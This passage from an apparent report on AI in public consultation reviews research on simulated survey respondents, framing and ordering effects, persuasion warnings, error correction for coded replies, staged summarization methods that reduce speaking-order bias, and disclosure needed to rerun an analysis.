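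The simulated effects followed the human pattern across frames and topics, with a correlation of 0.85 for Qwen. Part of that match may arise simply because news about crime affects views on crime spending more than views on health spending. Simulation might help a convener choose which wordings to test in a real split ballot. It can't reliably estimate the size of the effect, and a fixed correction wouldn't help because the amount of exaggeration differs between models.

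Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found that models can react even more strongly to wording. They ran each of 82 models 20 times on each of two versions of a life-or-death voting game. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if too few others choose it. Models chose B 4.3% of the time when the text stressed the individual's survival and 68.8% of the time when it described what would happen to the group. The share choosing B was higher with the group wording in all 11 model families, by 10 percentage points for DeepSeek and 100 for Mistral.

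Wang and Zhang treat the two versions as logically equivalent, but whether they are depends on how one reads them, as with the disease problem. Only the first version states outright that A is safe, and only the second states that everyone survives if most people choose B. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show that people would shift less. It is still a reason not to rely on a model's reaction to wording to predict how people would react.

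The order of the options can also affect simulated answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research showing that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labels of the options, and that models react to wording changes that don't affect people's answers. In a small check for *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), reversing the options also reversed the direction of one of three models' predicted gap between older and younger people. The check used only six answers per group, which is too few to measure the size of the effect reliably.

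In response to such problems, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) states in its *Code of Ethics* (2026) that AI-generated respondents are not participants, and requires researchers to label any they include in a study of public opinion. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force report (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), warns of serious risks if researchers use simulated answers for anything beyond clearly labelled pretesting, pilot work or exploration.

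A model may be more useful for editing questions than for answering them. In preliminary findings from NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, models' feedback on draft survey materials agreed closely with human reviewers' feedback. A false premise or a question that asks two things at once is visible in the text, so catching it doesn't require predicting anyone's answer.

### Protecting answers from the interviewer

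A convener that wants a percentage should ask everyone for a rating, in the same words, before any free conversation. A rating given first can't include a shift like the one Austin and colleagues found after AI interviews about immigration. If the survey covers several topics, all the ratings should come before the first conversation, since talking about cars might change how someone rates parking.

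In the same experiment, however, asking for the rating first also changed the reasons people gave afterwards. To measure both effects, the convener can randomly assign half the sample to give ratings before the interview and the other half after it.

The convener can also assign people at random to different models, or to different prompts for the same model. Rothschild and colleagues include this kind of check under sensitivity, one of their criteria for evaluating AI tools. The check would detect a large slant in one model but could miss a modest one. If the council divided 1,000 residents among three models, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be nearly 8 points.

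Comparing models also can't detect a slant they share. A randomly chosen group that answers the fixed questions without an interview is a better check, because no model has influenced its answers.

Another possible safeguard is to warn people that the AI may be slanted. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings on 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to change each person's mind in three exchanges, with instructions to be truthful. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens at random:

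| Message | Drop in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 1.20 | – |
| AI systems may still be biased, despite efforts to balance them | About the same | None measurable |
| ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus facts and a photo linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

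The 95% interval around the 28% runs from 16% to 40%. Even the strongest warning left nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's effect in place.

Two warnings worked, one telling Democrats that ChatGPT leaned right and the other telling Republicans that it leaned left. Both used true facts chosen to suit the reader, so they were themselves emphasis frames. The even-handed warning is the only one a council could fairly give everyone, and it had no measurable effect.

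The strongest warning made people argue more and weakened corrections that most economists would endorse, so it seems to have increased resistance without improving judgement. It also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, so a similar warning in a consultation might reduce participation. These results may not apply to an interviewer that only asks questions, because it gives people less to argue with.

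### Counting before writing

A convener can avoid vague claims about prevalence by coding every reply and using counts of the codes in the summary. The convener can then write "25 of 100 residents fear for local trade" instead of "many residents fear for local trade". Austin and colleagues found that models can be far off when they only estimate prevalence.

Coding errors carry over into the counts, and they can distort rare themes the most. Suppose a tool catches 90% of the replies that mention a theme but wrongly tags 5% of the rest. A theme in 50% of replies would come out at 47.5%, which is close. A theme in 2% of replies would come out at 6.7%, more than three times too high. If people check a random sample of replies and estimate both error rates, the convener can correct the figure:

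true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the rare theme, this gives (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 2%. A small error in the estimated false-alarm rate would make the correction unreliable, so it is safer for a person to read every reply the tool assigns to a rare theme. Neither method shows which themes should be on the list or how broad they should be.

Linking each quotation to the original reply guards against invented quotations, because software can check that the words appear there. Readers can also see what else the resident wrote. But a link doesn't show whether a quotation is typical. Picking quotations at random from the replies under each theme would make them more representative, though often duller.

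Having the summarizing model count opinions itself takes less work than coding them. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, told models to work out how many opinions were on each side and then write a summary that reflected those numbers. They used 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly balanced, and the rest leaned three to one one way or the other.

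The gains were small. When the prompt also told the model to think step by step, the share of review summaries rated unfair fell from 55.2% to 51.4% with GPT-4o mini and by about 2 points with GPT-4o. Lower scores are fairer on the paper's measures, although one caption labels such decreases as regressions. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, produced less fair review summaries with this prompt, and in one example it skipped the counting.

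About 67% of summaries of political tweets were unfair, with or without the counting instruction. A similar share of the tweet sets leaned to one side, so the models, or the software that scored the summaries, may have treated nearly every set as evenly balanced. Summaries were fairest when the researchers gave the model the true counts, which is a good reason to do the counting separately.

### Summarizing in stages

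Simply telling a model to be fair may not help, and can even backfire. In the European Parliament study, the coefficients published by Cunningham and colleagues imply that the equal-attention instruction, which did nothing to reduce the effect of speaking order, also made GPT-5 less faithful to speakers throughout the debate. Its score in the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28. The researchers had more success with a two-level method:

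1. The model summarizes each speech separately under fixed headings, including issue, position, argument and proposal.
2. It combines all the issues into one summary, all the positions into another, and does the same for arguments and proposals.
3. It writes the final summary from these four.

A one-level version skips the second step. The table compares the methods by the largest difference between a speaker's score at the start, middle and end of a debate, calculated from the published coefficients. A smaller difference means more even treatment.

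| Model | All speeches at once | One level | Two levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The two-level method reduced the differences in all five models, but the one-level method made them much larger in the two small models, mainly by favouring whoever spoke last. With Phi-4, the last speaker's score rose to about 0.55, while speakers in the middle stayed at 0.08. A convener therefore can't assume that every kind of staging will help.

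A summary can also treat speakers equally by representing them all badly. Gemma 3's two-level scores were about 0.1 throughout the debate. With Claude Sonnet 4, the middle speakers' score rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but the first speakers' score fell from 0.46 to 0.38. Gaps between languages and parties remained.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of staging, in which the model that writes the summary doesn't determine the group's view. A model first records whether each film review is positive or negative on up to seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. Software then picks the overall verdict with the smallest total distance from all the reviews, and the writing model only turns that verdict into prose.

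Another model scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they conveyed the prevalence of each opinion. The method raised the score from 1.3 to 6.6 for a small Llama model and from 3.5 to 7.0 for a larger one, compared with a prompt that combined all the reviews at once. Qwen3 14B gained only 0.3 points. GPT-5's score fell from 6.8 to 6.3 when the researchers combined the two methods. The approach may therefore be most useful to a council that runs a small model on its own computers to protect residents' privacy.

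The method could still hide minority views. If the software only adds up the distances, its result for each aspect is the majority view. Suppose 70 residents expect the closure to make the street safer and 30 don't. "Safer" conflicts with 30 replies and "not safer" with 70, so the software chooses "safer", and the summary omits the other 30 residents' view unless it also includes the count. A fixed list of aspects would also leave out unexpected points, such as the resident's warning about the ambulance station.

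### Asking participants to check the draft

Participants can catch misunderstandings that an official would miss. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes software from a Dutch company, Dembrane, for use at public meetings. People record small-group conversations on their phones, and the software transcribes and analyzes them before anyone leaves. Participants can then challenge its account of what they said. Dembrane claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, which is evidence of demand but doesn't show that the analyses are accurate. According to the blog, such checks also can't make the people in the room more representative of everyone the decision affects.

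In the Habermas Machine experiments, the revised statements seemed to give minority opinions more weight, which is indirect evidence that feedback changes a text. But people also tend to approve what a machine shows them, as respondents did with the chatbot's categories in Barari and colleagues' experiment. Asking people "What is missing or wrong?" is therefore probably better than asking "Is this summary right?"

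A convener could test whether participants catch omissions in a draft summary by leaving a theme out of the version shown to a random group of them. If only 10% of those in the group who raised the theme notice that it is gone, participants' approval of the real draft is weak evidence that it leaves nothing out. The convener would have to show the group the full version afterwards.

### What an outsider would need to rerun the analysis

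None of these safeguards lets outsiders verify the result unless the convener publishes enough for them to repeat the work. The closest official guidance is AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a list of what survey researchers should publish with their results. The table compares it with what a rerun would require:

| Needed for a rerun | On AAPOR's list? |
| --- | --- |
| Every version of the questions, with options and lead-ins | Yes |
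| The AI interviewer's instructions | Yes |
| Rules for excluding replies | Yes |
| The themes and the coding prompt | Mostly: the coding scheme, parameters and decision rules |
| The exact model version and settings | Partly: the platform and parameters used for coding |
| What people checked and what they changed | Partly: the steps at which they checked the AI's work |
| The replies, with the codes assigned to each | Not mentioned |
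| The prompt for the written summary, and the model's draft | Not mentioned |

The list would let a reader judge how the convener asked its questions, but not whether the report reflects the answers. It also lets researchers mark details of the AI's tasks or the human checks as unknown. The Canadian government left almost the opposite gap in its AI strategy consultation by releasing the answers but not its prompts or sorting criteria.

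The AAPOR task force's required disclosures cover the AI's tasks, the number of human respondents and the human checks. It also describes "enhanced" disclosures for studies that others need to reproduce. These seem clearly warranted when a government claims that its consultation shows what the public wants. But AAPOR sets standards for survey researchers and can't require a government to follow them.

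Full disclosure has practical limits. In a small town, a reply about disabled access might identify its author even without a name, so the convener may have to restrict some replies to approved researchers. Rerunning the prompts will rarely produce the same text, so outsiders should compare the counts and main findings rather than the exact wording. The developer may also have withdrawn the model, so the convener should publish the original outputs as well as the prompts.

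Publishing the prompts and coding rules before the replies arrive would stop a convener from trying several versions and keeping the one with the results it liked best. But it wouldn't reveal whether the council had already tested ten descriptions of the closure in private, so the council would also have to publish its pilot studies.
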